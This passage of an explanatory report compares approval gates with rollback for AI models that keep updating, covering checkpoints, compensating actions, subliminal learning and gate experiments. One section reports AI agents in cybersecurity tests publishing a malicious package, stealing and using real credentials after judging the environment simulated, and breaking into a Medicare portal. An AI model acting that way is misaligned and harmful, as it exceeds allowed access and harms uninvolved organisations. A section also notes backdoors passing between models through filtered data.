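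| Retrain without the bad data | An earlier checkpoint, the data and the training record | Rebuilt from the remaining data | Completely, if the operator finds all the bad data |
| Approximate unlearning | Examples of the bad behaviour | Mostly kept | Uncertain, and further training may bring it back |

For a serious fault, the first and third remedies work well together. The operator returns to a checkpoint immediately, then rebuilds what it can from clean data at a slower pace.

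### When the old version no longer fits

A checkpoint preserves the model but not the conditions in which it worked well. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that keep learning new skills. Reverting ordinary software normally restores a state known to work, but a learned skill's old settings may no longer work if the robot's surroundings have changed since it learned them.

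*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the changes that deployed systems face. Digital systems face new tasks, tools and software interfaces. Robots face these too, along with worn grippers and sensors that have drifted out of calibration. A controller trained with an old gripper may work badly with its replacement.

A saved version of CodeBot could be out of date after four days. If the company moved to a new version of a software library on day 2, the restored model goes back to suggesting code for the old version. If engineers renamed a tool on day 3, the restored model calls the tool by a name that no longer exists. Before restoring a saved model, the operator should test it on current requests with the current tools, even if it scored well last week.

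### A reversal that made things worse

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, and one of its attempts to undo the fault made it spread, according to an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had written new code for a program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges and could split an order into several smaller ones. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and it didn't retest the function.

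From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. When orders carrying the reused flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after the customers' orders were filled.

While trying to find the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. The SEC's order doesn't give separate figures for the losses before and after the code was removed.

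Knight restored its old code while still receiving orders meant for the new code. An AI operator makes the same mistake if it restores old weights but keeps a new prompt or tool that the old model interprets differently. Knight's old code was also a poor fallback because nobody had tested it since 2005. Stopping orders would have been safer than changing versions during live trading, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

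### Users who don't want the model to change

Users also get used to a model and may object when it disappears, as some did in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. That was a move to a newer model, not a rollback like the reversal of the sycophantic update in April.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed the option to choose older models. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

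Users objected to losing GPT-4o for practical reasons as well as out of attachment to its manner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers. The model's removal suddenly made that effort useless. Many also found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks.

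OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had more of the warmth people missed. Developers kept access through OpenAI's API for the time being. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counts 641 days between GPT-4o's release and this retirement, so users had much longer to adapt to it than anyone has with a version that lasts five hours.

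A rollback after four days should therefore meet less resistance, but users could still object if they enjoy the fault, as people who liked the flattery in April's update had reason to. Advance notice helped OpenAI retire GPT-4o, but it isn't much use here because the fault would keep doing harm during the notice period. Keeping the faulty version available as an option, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would also leave the fault in service.

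## Effects that remain after the model is restored

Restoring CodeBot's earlier weights doesn't repair the unsafe payment code that developers have already accepted. The company may also have used the faulty version's output to send emails, make payments or train other models. The operator has to deal with these effects separately from the rollback, and it can't reverse some of them.

### Undoing, compensating and confining

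Undoing an effect means putting things back as they were, for instance by restoring a deleted file from a copy. Compensating for it means taking a new action that offsets it. An operator can also confine effects by limiting in advance what the system can do.

The difference between undoing and compensating comes from database practice. A transaction is a group of changes that a database either completes or cancels as a whole. Until the changes become final, the database can cancel them and leave no trace. A job that takes hours or involves several companies is impractical to run as one transaction, because everyone else would have to wait for it to finish. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed breaking such a job, which they called a saga, into smaller transactions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how each small transaction comes with a compensating operation that can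 reverse its side effects.

Suppose an AI agent booking a trip pays for a flight and then a hotel, but the car booking fails. The agent undoes the bookings in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then claiming a refund for the flight. The refund offsets the payment but doesn't erase it. Both appear on the bank statement, and if the payment overdrew the account, the customer may still owe a fee.

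| Effect | Undo | Compensate | Confine beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a project file | Restore a saved copy | Rewrite the file | Give the agent access to one folder |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier | Cancel the payment before it becomes final | Obtain a refund | Cap the amount it can spend |
| The agent emails a secret to a stranger | Recall the email within the first moments, if the service allows it | Warn the people concerned | Let the agent read email but not send it |

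*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent and its surroundings. An operator can always roll back the agent's context (the text it is working from) by deleting the latest part. The operator can only partly undo changes to the outside world, and how much depends on the action.

Rolling back only the agent can cause new harm. If the operator restores an agent's memory from before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists duplicated actions and the reuse of already used-up permissions among the failures of recovery. The survey recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record later turns out to be bad, the operator has a limited list of effects to correct.

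Developers used CodeBot 2,000 times a day, so they used it 6,500 times in the 78 hours the bad lesson was live. If one use in 100 produced a connection without the certificate check, a log of the edits that touched connections could cut the search from 6,500 uses to about 65. Those places stay open to attack until someone fixes them, so the lasting harm (I) can keep growing after the rollback.

### People's decisions and software already installed

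OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day, but users who had already acted on its encouragement could not reverse their decisions as easily. An operator can tell affected users that a faulty version advised them if it recorded which version each person used. The warning may come too late for someone who has already resigned or ended a friendship. Users may also resist it, since people who used a flattering chatbot in the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues became more convinced that they had been in the right.

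Software already on other people's machines also remains after a withdrawal. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update within hours, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but by then the update had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing one million machines takes 250,000 hours of work.

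CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but that only affected what the company sent out next. An operator that runs a model on its own servers is in a better position, because it can change the version for every user at once. An operator that installs learned updates on phones, cars or customers' computers has to be sure that a device running a bad version can still receive the old one.

### What agents have already done

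An agent can act on systems that belong to strangers, who may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of text in a made-up company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

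Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the made-up company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that the whole environment was a simulation.

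The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package copied the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into more of the company's systems.

Removing the package prevented further downloads but couldn't recover the credentials. The security company could compensate by cancelling them and issuing new ones, but it still had to find out what the model had done with the old ones. Anthropic discovered the incident only in a review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found two further incidents. In one, an older model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic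 says that the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the activity.

In the second case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

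OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible 29 days later, using an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

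The known damage was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency could delete the test file and close the security hole, but nobody can make disclosed information secret again. This hardly matters for file names, but it would be most of the harm if medical histories were disclosed.

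Physical damage can also outlast a rollback. Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged. In 2016, for example, Japan's Hitomi satellite began to turn because of an error in its control system. Its thrusters should have stopped the turning, but ground staff had earlier sent it the wrong thruster settings, so the thrusters made it spin faster until parts broke off. Correcting the settings could not have repaired the satellite, and Japan's space agency gave it up.

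Although none of these incidents came from a model that updated itself, they are good evidence of what rollback can't do. Reverting to earlier weights or settings would not have recovered the credentials, closed the hole in the portal or repaired the satellite. In the two AI cases, the developers found the harm by reviewing old records. An operator that keeps only the current version's logs, or deletes logs when it rolls back, could not do this.

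### Traits that pass into other models

Developers often train one model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. If the company has used CodeBot's answers to train a smaller model, rolling back CodeBot does not change the smaller one. A trait can also pass between models through data that never mentions it, so searching the training data, as OpenAI could do for goblins, may not reveal it.

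Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and described its design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

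Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the openly available Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. One explanation is that the effect comes from the points in the number lists where the teacher and student would choose different digits. Nief and colleagues report that other researchers showed that excluding those points from training removed the effect.

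Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number lists each and asked them each of 50 questions 100 times. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it depended on the training method and the model. The students learned through LoRA, a common adapter whose "rank" limits how complicated a change it can make. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all of the model's weights, and it didn't appear in Llama 3.1, another open model.

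The new trait also depended on the system prompt. A rank-8 Qwen student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's normal one. An approval test that used only the normal prompt would have missed the trait.

Later work extends the effect beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The researchers then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, after filtering out anything connected with the task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that both this skill and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) can pass to students in this way.

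Transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes a recent finding that it can also happen between different models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. The restored CodeBot and its faulty successor come from the same original model. If the operator also updates through adapters, two of the conditions that favour transfer are present, so training the restored model on the faulty version's answers would be risky, even if the operator first deleted every answer about certificates.

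Cursor's live training adjusts all of Composer's weights, and the results from Nief and colleagues suggest that this carries less risk. But they tested mainly two small open models, and they couldn't determine why the effect is so reliable in OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. An operator has some means of checking, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the student's adapter without the teacher's data.

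### Why the data don't return at once

Even data the operator collects after the rollback may differ from data it collected before the fault, because people adapt to a system that makes decisions about them or works with them. They don't immediately return to their old behavior when the operator restores the earlier model.

Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction influences what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to public health measures, which slow the disease. As a result, each version of a model that keeps learning helps produce the data that the next version learns from.

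In the first formal account, by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, the data depend only on the model currently in use. If that were always true, restoring the old model would immediately bring back the old data. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the data also depend on what people were doing before. Suppose a bank's faulty model gives better scores to people with several credit cards, and applicants respond by getting more. When the bank restores its old model, the applicants still have the extra cards.

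One version of their theory has a simple formula:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δ·D(θₜ)

Here dₜ is the mix of data in round t, and D(θₜ) is the mix that people would eventually produce if the model θₜ stayed in service. In each round, a share δ of the mix shifts to the current model's pattern while the rest stays as it was. If a faulty model is live for k rounds and the operator then restores the old one, the share of the data that still reflects the faulty model after m more rounds is

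[1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ] × (1 − δ)ᵐ

Suppose one round is a day and the fault lasted four days. The table compares users who adapt slowly, with 10% of the mix shifting each day, and users who adapt quickly, with 50% shifting.

| Days after rollback | Still reflecting the fault, slow adaptation (δ = 0.1) | Still reflecting the fault, fast adaptation (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 5.9% |
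| 7 | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| 14 | 7.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |

A short fault has less effect on users who adapt slowly, but the effect lasts longer. In the slow case, the affected share takes 34 days to fall below 1%, although the fault lasted only four days. Emptying the training queue, as described earlier, may therefore not be enough, because new records that arrive a week after the rollback still partly reflect the bad version.

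Whether the disturbance dies out also depends on how strongly the model and its users influence each other. Brown and colleagues give a minimal example in which the model always learns to predict the latest data value, and the next value is

1 + ε × (current data) + ε × (model's prediction)

If a fault leaves the current data too high by some amount, the retrained model's prediction will be too high by the same amount. Both errors feed into the next value, so each round of retraining multiplies the error by 2ε. With ε = 0.3, the error shrinks by 40% each round and is almost gone after ten. With ε = 0.6, it grows by 20% each round and is about six times its original size after ten. In that case, restoring the old model once doesn't help if training then continues on the disturbed data.

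One remedy is to keep the restored model fixed until people's behavior has settled again, and only then resume training. Brown and colleagues proved that this leads to a stable model and stable data under certain conditions. Retraining every round also works under similar conditions, and usually takes fewer rounds. When some groups simply respond later than others, the two methods take about equally long, but waiting requires less retraining. The proofs assume a well-behaved training problem with a single best solution, which large language models don't have. They therefore show how data can lag, but can't be used to predict how long the lag will last for CodeBot.

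*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* adds that releasing new versions too eagerly can shift the data so much that it is hard for the process to settle. A five-hour release cycle could have this problem even if no single version is harmful. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the current data as the state of the system and each deployment as an action that changes it. In these terms, a rollback is another deployment, which starts from the data that the faulty version left behind.

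### The case for judging results afterwards

All these lasting effects are reasons to catch mistakes before they happen. However, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that it is often better to let an AI agent act and have a person check the result. Code is hard to understand, so a person who approves a command before it runs may not know what it will do, and the result is often much easier to judge.

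This only works if a bad result does limited harm, so Patil and colleagues built GoEX, a program that combines undo with confinement. When an agent proposes an action through another company's service, such as posting a message, GoEX looks in a table for an action that reverses it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model can get each kind of reversal wrong once. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

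GoEX offers two ways to undo database changes. In the first, the language model writes a reverse operation, which GoEX can test on a small artificial copy of the database. Other people can keep working in the meantime, but the reversal may have unexpected effects. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees a clean undo but slows the database down. It also resembles pre-approval because the change isn't final until the user agrees, except that the user sees the result before deciding.

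When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. A user who asks the agent to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, gives it access to Slack but not to a bank account. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that users may tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but refuse to give an agent access to their money. They also acknowledge that checking the process is sometimes better, for example when an agent prepares an audit report.

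The argument is plausible for new weights, which a reviewer can judge only by how the candidate behaves. It is weaker when a bad result looks good. CodeBot's code connects to the server without the certificate check, so a developer who judges only the result will accept it. *GoEX* describes a design and doesn't measure how well people judge results compared with proposals. It also warns that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive late, when other work may already depend on those actions.

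Researchers have since made recovery more systematic, as in two systems that *POLAR* (2026) describes. When SagaLLM plans a job, it prepares a compensating action for each step, and it runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS divides repairs to computer systems into limited transactions and logs every action, so that an "undo agent" can reverse them if a severity measure indicates that the repair has gone badly. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the details of each compensation, and the model can make those details up. *POLAR* objects that nobody can inspect the recovery path in such systems until after the action. Before an agent acts, its alternative scores how reversible the action is and lists the likely side effects.

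Other proposals make the check depend on the kind of action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the operator classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last kind. According to the paper, rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of the software companies now use to run agents. If several agents act at once, for example, compensating for one agent's actions may require changes to what the others did.

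Official advice has moved in the same direction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published guidance in July 2026, before the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach. The guidance calls for explicit limits on what agents can do by themselves, logs of their actions, and ways to interrupt them and reverse what they have done where necessary. Few systems can reverse an agent's actions. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back.

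## Experiments that compare gates, rollback and no check

Qin and colleagues compared a gate, a rollback rule and no check in a simulated-robot experiment, and the gate did best. In another simulation from 2026, a system that adopted every update learned far more than systems with gates. These results don't conflict, because the experiments used very different updates and gates.

### A robot with deliberately damaged updates

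The two-armed robot must insert a peg into a hole. Four neural networks take turns controlling it, and reinforcement learning retrains them in every iteration. Qin and colleagues ran each arrangement four times for 13 iterations, each time with a different random seed (the starting point for a run's random choices). At iterations 5, 8 and 11 they damaged the candidate by adding random noise to all its weights, for a total of 12 damaged updates per arrangement.

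- The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent on 30 fresh test episodes each. It accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's.
- The rollback rule accepted every candidate. It restored the previous version if the reward in service fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations.
- With no deployment check, every candidate went into service and stayed there.

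For example, if the last three rewards were 300, 310 and 320, a reward below 263.5 would trigger the rollback rule. The researchers used reward, a running score for progress, because the robot finished the task too rarely for its success rate to show the damage. In all three arrangements, each network also had a built-in check that could undo its bad training rounds, so even the third arrangement had some protection.

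| Result | Gate | Rollback | No deployment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged updates caught | 12 of 12, before release | 9 of 12, after release | None |
| Undamaged updates refused or reverted | 22.5% | None | None |
| Average drop in reward from a damaged update | None (1.0% rise) | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Average recovery time | None needed | 0.9 iterations | 0.9 iterations in 11 cases; no recovery in one |
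| Extra test episodes per iteration | 60 | None | None |

Rollback couldn't have reduced the initial drop, because it releases the damaged version just as the setup without a check does. The gap between 17.6% and 14.5% is therefore most likely due to chance. The averages for single runs overlap, ranging from 12.2% to 21.9% with rollback and from 7.7% to 18.9% without a check.

Rollback didn't shorten the average recovery either, since one more round of training usually repaired the damage. This result probably understates rollback's value against faults that a system learns from its users, such as CodeBot's missing certificate check, because further training on the same feedback would reinforce them.

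### What the robot experiment leaves open

The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Qin and colleagues chose enough noise to cut the reward by well over 10%, and the damaged versions scored 16.0% to 36.4% below the incumbent in testing. A gate with a 10% margin was almost certain to refuse them. Even if the 12 cases were independent, a gate that accepted 22% of such updates would have a 5% chance of refusing all 12, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The cases were not independent, because three came from each run, so the experiment is closer to four observations than to 12.

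The gate refused none of the undamaged candidates in two runs, but 40% and 50% of them in the other two. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a robot worse. The experiment therefore doesn't measure α, the chance of accepting a beneficial update.

All three of the rollback rule's misses came from one run, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% on the rule's own measure, each within the 15% allowance. Qin and colleagues also added different amounts of noise to the final version from each run, three times per amount, to see how the rule responds to smaller faults.

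| Amount of noise | Average drop in reward, lowest and highest run | Times the rule acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No drop | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 (as in the main experiment) | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

The rule ignores losses below 15% by design, and such a loss soon becomes part of its baseline. If the reward falls from 310 to 270 and stays there, after two iterations the median of the last three is 270, and the reward can then fall to about 230 without triggering the rule. CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, might catch a lasting loss of this size, but the researchers didn't test it. The gate compared candidates only with the version in service, so it didn't rule out bio-creep.

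The rollback was also incomplete because it restored the networks' weights but not each network's record of its best reward. The built-in check could therefore keep comparing new versions with a version that was no longer in use.

The gate was a program, so the experiment measured the accuracy of pre-approval and the resources used for testing, but not the effects of waiting for a human reviewer. The simulator also made rollback easier in one respect, because it provided each version's reward at every iteration. An operator who relies on users' complaints would have to wait longer for evidence of a problem.

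### When adopting every update worked better

A gate can avoid all bad approvals by approving nothing. Ma and Wu (2026) therefore argue in *When Validation Stops Learning* that a test of a gate should also count missed opportunities, which are rounds in which at least one candidate met the requirements but the system adopted none that did.

In the experiment, a simulated robot pushes an object a set distance with a single push. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object moves. The robot starts with two tasks and meets the other eight one at a time, and at each stage the gate can use up to 2,000 test episodes. The gate accepts a candidate only with strong statistical evidence that it raises success on the new task by at least 5 percentage points and loses no more than 5 points on any old task.

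The table shows averages over 32 runs.

| Policy | Updates adopted | Final success on all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Adopt every update, trained on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% |
| Adopt every update, trained on new and old tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| Adopt if the robot's own prediction model approves | 87.1% | 98.4% |

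Adopting every update gave both the best result and the worst, depending on how the robot was trained. When it trained only on the new task, 251 of 256 updates damaged old skills beyond the limit. When it also practised on stored examples of old tasks (replay), no update did. Fifteen replay updates still broke the rules, only because they improved the new task by less than 5 points.

The two gates differ in how they measure uncertainty. Both run the old and new versions on the same trials and score each pair of results as +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The range-based gate takes into account only that scores lie between −1 and +1. Its margin of uncertainty is

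r = √(2 ln(2m/a) / n)

where m is the number of tasks it must check, n is the number of pairs per task, and a is the chance of error allowed for this update. For the first update m is 3 and a is about 0.03. Getting r down to 0.05 then takes 4,229 pairs per task, or 25,374 episodes in total, even if the two versions behave identically on the old tasks.

The paired gate counts how often the two versions get different results. If they never differ, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points takes 117 pairs, the smallest number n for which 0.95ⁿ is below about 0.0025.

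But the requirement rises with every update, because the gate has more old skills to protect and less of its error allowance left. By the fourth update it has six tasks to check, so the 2,000 episodes provide only 166 pairs per task, while the formula requires 185. The gate could therefore approve at most the first three of the eight updates (37.5%), however good the rest were. It adopted 37.1% and missed 60.4% of its opportunities. In a separate comparison where every gate was tested on the same series of candidates, the paired gate approved 229 of 256 updates with 20,000 episodes per stage.

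The prediction model did nearly as well as replay and needed no test episodes. But such a check can fail. In a second experiment, Ma and Wu trained a prediction model on gentle pushes. Harder pushes moved the object less than the gentle ones would suggest. After a search through 256 possible actions, the model overestimated the chosen action's chance of success by about 41 percentage points.

This is good evidence that an overly demanding gate can stop a system from learning, but weak evidence for removing gates. Ma and Wu deliberately made it easy to learn a new task without disturbing old ones, and they used no physical robot. The gated systems also chose among four kinds of candidate, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of adding a gate to replay updates alone. It also didn't test rollback or measure the consequences of failures while the robot was learning.

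### Learning how readily to approve

An operator often doesn't know in advance how good its candidate updates will be, and the approval rules that Feng and colleagues designed against bio-creep depend on stable conditions. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates as results come in.

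The method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves every new model immediately. Another repeatedly tests models and picks the one with the best record, and a third gradually moves weight away from models that do badly. The last always abstains, making no prediction and, for example, referring the patient to a doctor instead. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty c.

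At first every strategy has equal weight. After each round the method multiplies a strategy's weight by

e^(−λ × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The loss measures how bad the strategy's predictions were, and λ sets how fast the method learns. Feng's simulations used a λ of about 1.6. At that rate, a strategy that loses 0.2 more per round than another has only 4% of the other's weight after ten rounds.

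The option to abstain makes a guarantee possible. The strategy that always abstains never loses more than c per round, and the method can't do much worse over time than the best strategy in its pool. With m strategies and T rounds, a standard result limits the expected average loss to

(λc + (ln m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ))

If c is 0.15, m is 10, T is 50 and λ is 0.7, the limit is 0.30, twice the penalty for abstaining every time. Feng proves a tighter limit by assuming that conditions change by a bounded amount between rounds. Under that assumption, the method in this example can learn almost three times as fast with the same limit of 0.30.

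The guarantee is still loose. In the simulations, it allowed an average loss 60% above c, which Feng had set equal to the first model's loss. It also covers only the average, so the loss in a single round can be much higher.

Feng simulated 50 rounds with 75 new labelled cases in each. Repeated testing did well when conditions were stable, but badly when the data changed each time it approved a model. The strategy that gradually shifts weight showed the opposite pattern. A version of learning-to-approve with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings. It abstained more often when conditions repeatedly became worse for new models than when they were stable.

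In the first of two tests on real records, a model predicted deaths among intensive care patients over ten years, and Feng simulated a developer who retrained it every quarter on the previous two years of data. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period. Approving every new model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while repeated testing and learning-to-approve both averaged about 0.08. Feng still considers blind approval too risky in practice.

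In the second test, the developer trained a new model each month to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews, using only the previous month's reviews. Repeated testing did best, with learning-to-approve close behind. Models trained on one month of data are probably less dependable than those trained on two years, which would leave more bad models for testing to catch.

The method needs correct answers for a representative sample in every round, and it tracks only one measure of performance. It may average the predictions of many approved models. This takes little compute for a small medical classifier, but an operator of a large language model would have to keep many versions running. If abstaining means asking a person, some of the human workload returns.

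Later work limits what an update can change instead of deciding whether to approve it. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) leaves the original model as it is and adds a small formula that adjusts its predictions. The formula can also include a second model that keeps retraining. After each new result, the formula updates how much weight it gives each model, without an approval step.

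Because the formula can always return to the original model's predictions, the researchers could prove a limit on how much worse than the original the system does on average. The proof makes no assumption about how the data change. In most tests, they set the limit at 5% of the original's loss.

The experiment tested the system on records of 108,002 hospital admissions, where it predicted a diagnosis of chronic lung disease. On a standard accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the original model averaged 0.904 and the adjusted versions averaged 0.924 and 0.925. The proof doesn't directly apply to language models, because they have no equally simple formula for blending their answers with an older version's.

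### Why gates helped in some settings and hurt in others

Gates help when many candidate updates are harmful. In Ma and Wu's simulation, the paired gate reached 59.6%, far better than adopting every update trained on the new task alone but far worse than adopting every replay update.

Luo and colleagues describe two more simulations in which unchecked updates were unreliable and gates helped. In one, an AI agent kept revising the control software around a robot. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, but requiring each revision to compete with the current version raised success from 51% to 67%. In the other, a system called Robo-COP adopted a retrained model only after verifying an improvement and reached 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule.

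Results also depend on whether a gate accepts or rejects a candidate when the evidence is weak. The gate in the peg experiment accepted a candidate unless its measured reward was more than 10% lower, so most undamaged candidates still got through with only 30 test episodes per version. Ma and Wu's gates refused every candidate that lacked strong evidence on every task, so they allowed no updates when there was too little testing. An operator who can run only a few tests has to choose between letting some subtle harm through and stopping useful learning.

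A gate also needs tests that predict how the candidate will perform after release. Repeated testing failed in Feng's simulation when conditions changed after each approval, because the results came from conditions that no longer existed. Refusing updates isn't safe either when conditions change. The original hospital and Yelp models both got worse without updates.

Finally, the experiments measured different losses. Qin and colleagues measured the reward lost while a damaged version was in service, which a gate can prevent. Ma and Wu measured the robot's skill at the end of training, so their results would not have reflected harm from an update that was corrected after one round. If the robot could break the peg or injure someone in that round, their measure would make adopting every update look better than it is.

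## When approval first is worth its cost

An operator choosing between approval first and rollback has to weigh the harm from bad updates, including harm that rollback can't undo, against the benefit lost when good updates are refused or delayed. The rule below expresses both in the same unit. It is a simplified, unpublished model made for this comparison, and nobody has tested it on a real system.

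### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a good update gains b per day for S days, after which an equal improvement would have arrived anyway. If the operator applies it at once, it is worth

G = bS

A bad update does harm h per day (not per use, as earlier) until the operator has fully reversed it after T days. It also leaves lasting harm I, so its total loss is

L = hT + I

Approval takes d days, where d is less than S, and costs c per candidate in testing and reviewers' time. As before, π is the share of candidates that are good, α is the chance that the gate accepts a good candidate, and β is the chance that it accepts a bad one.

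If the operator applies every update at once, the average result per candidate is

πbS − (1 − π)(hT + I)

Under approval first, a good update helps only if the gate accepts it, and it then has S − d days left. A bad one does harm only if the gate accepts it. The average result is

παb(S − d) − (1 − π)β(hT + I) − c

Approval first is better when the second result is higher than the first, which simplifies to

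(1 − π)(1 − β)(hT + I) > π[(1 − α)bS + αbd] + c

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the gate refuses or delays good updates, plus the cost of review. Unlike the condition from Cheng and colleagues, this rule compares the gate with applying every update immediately.

The rule assumes that the operator monitors updates equally well under both arrangements, so T is the same. But an operator may watch an approved update less closely, and a fault that got past a careful reviewer may be harder for a monitor to notice. Either would make approval less valuable.

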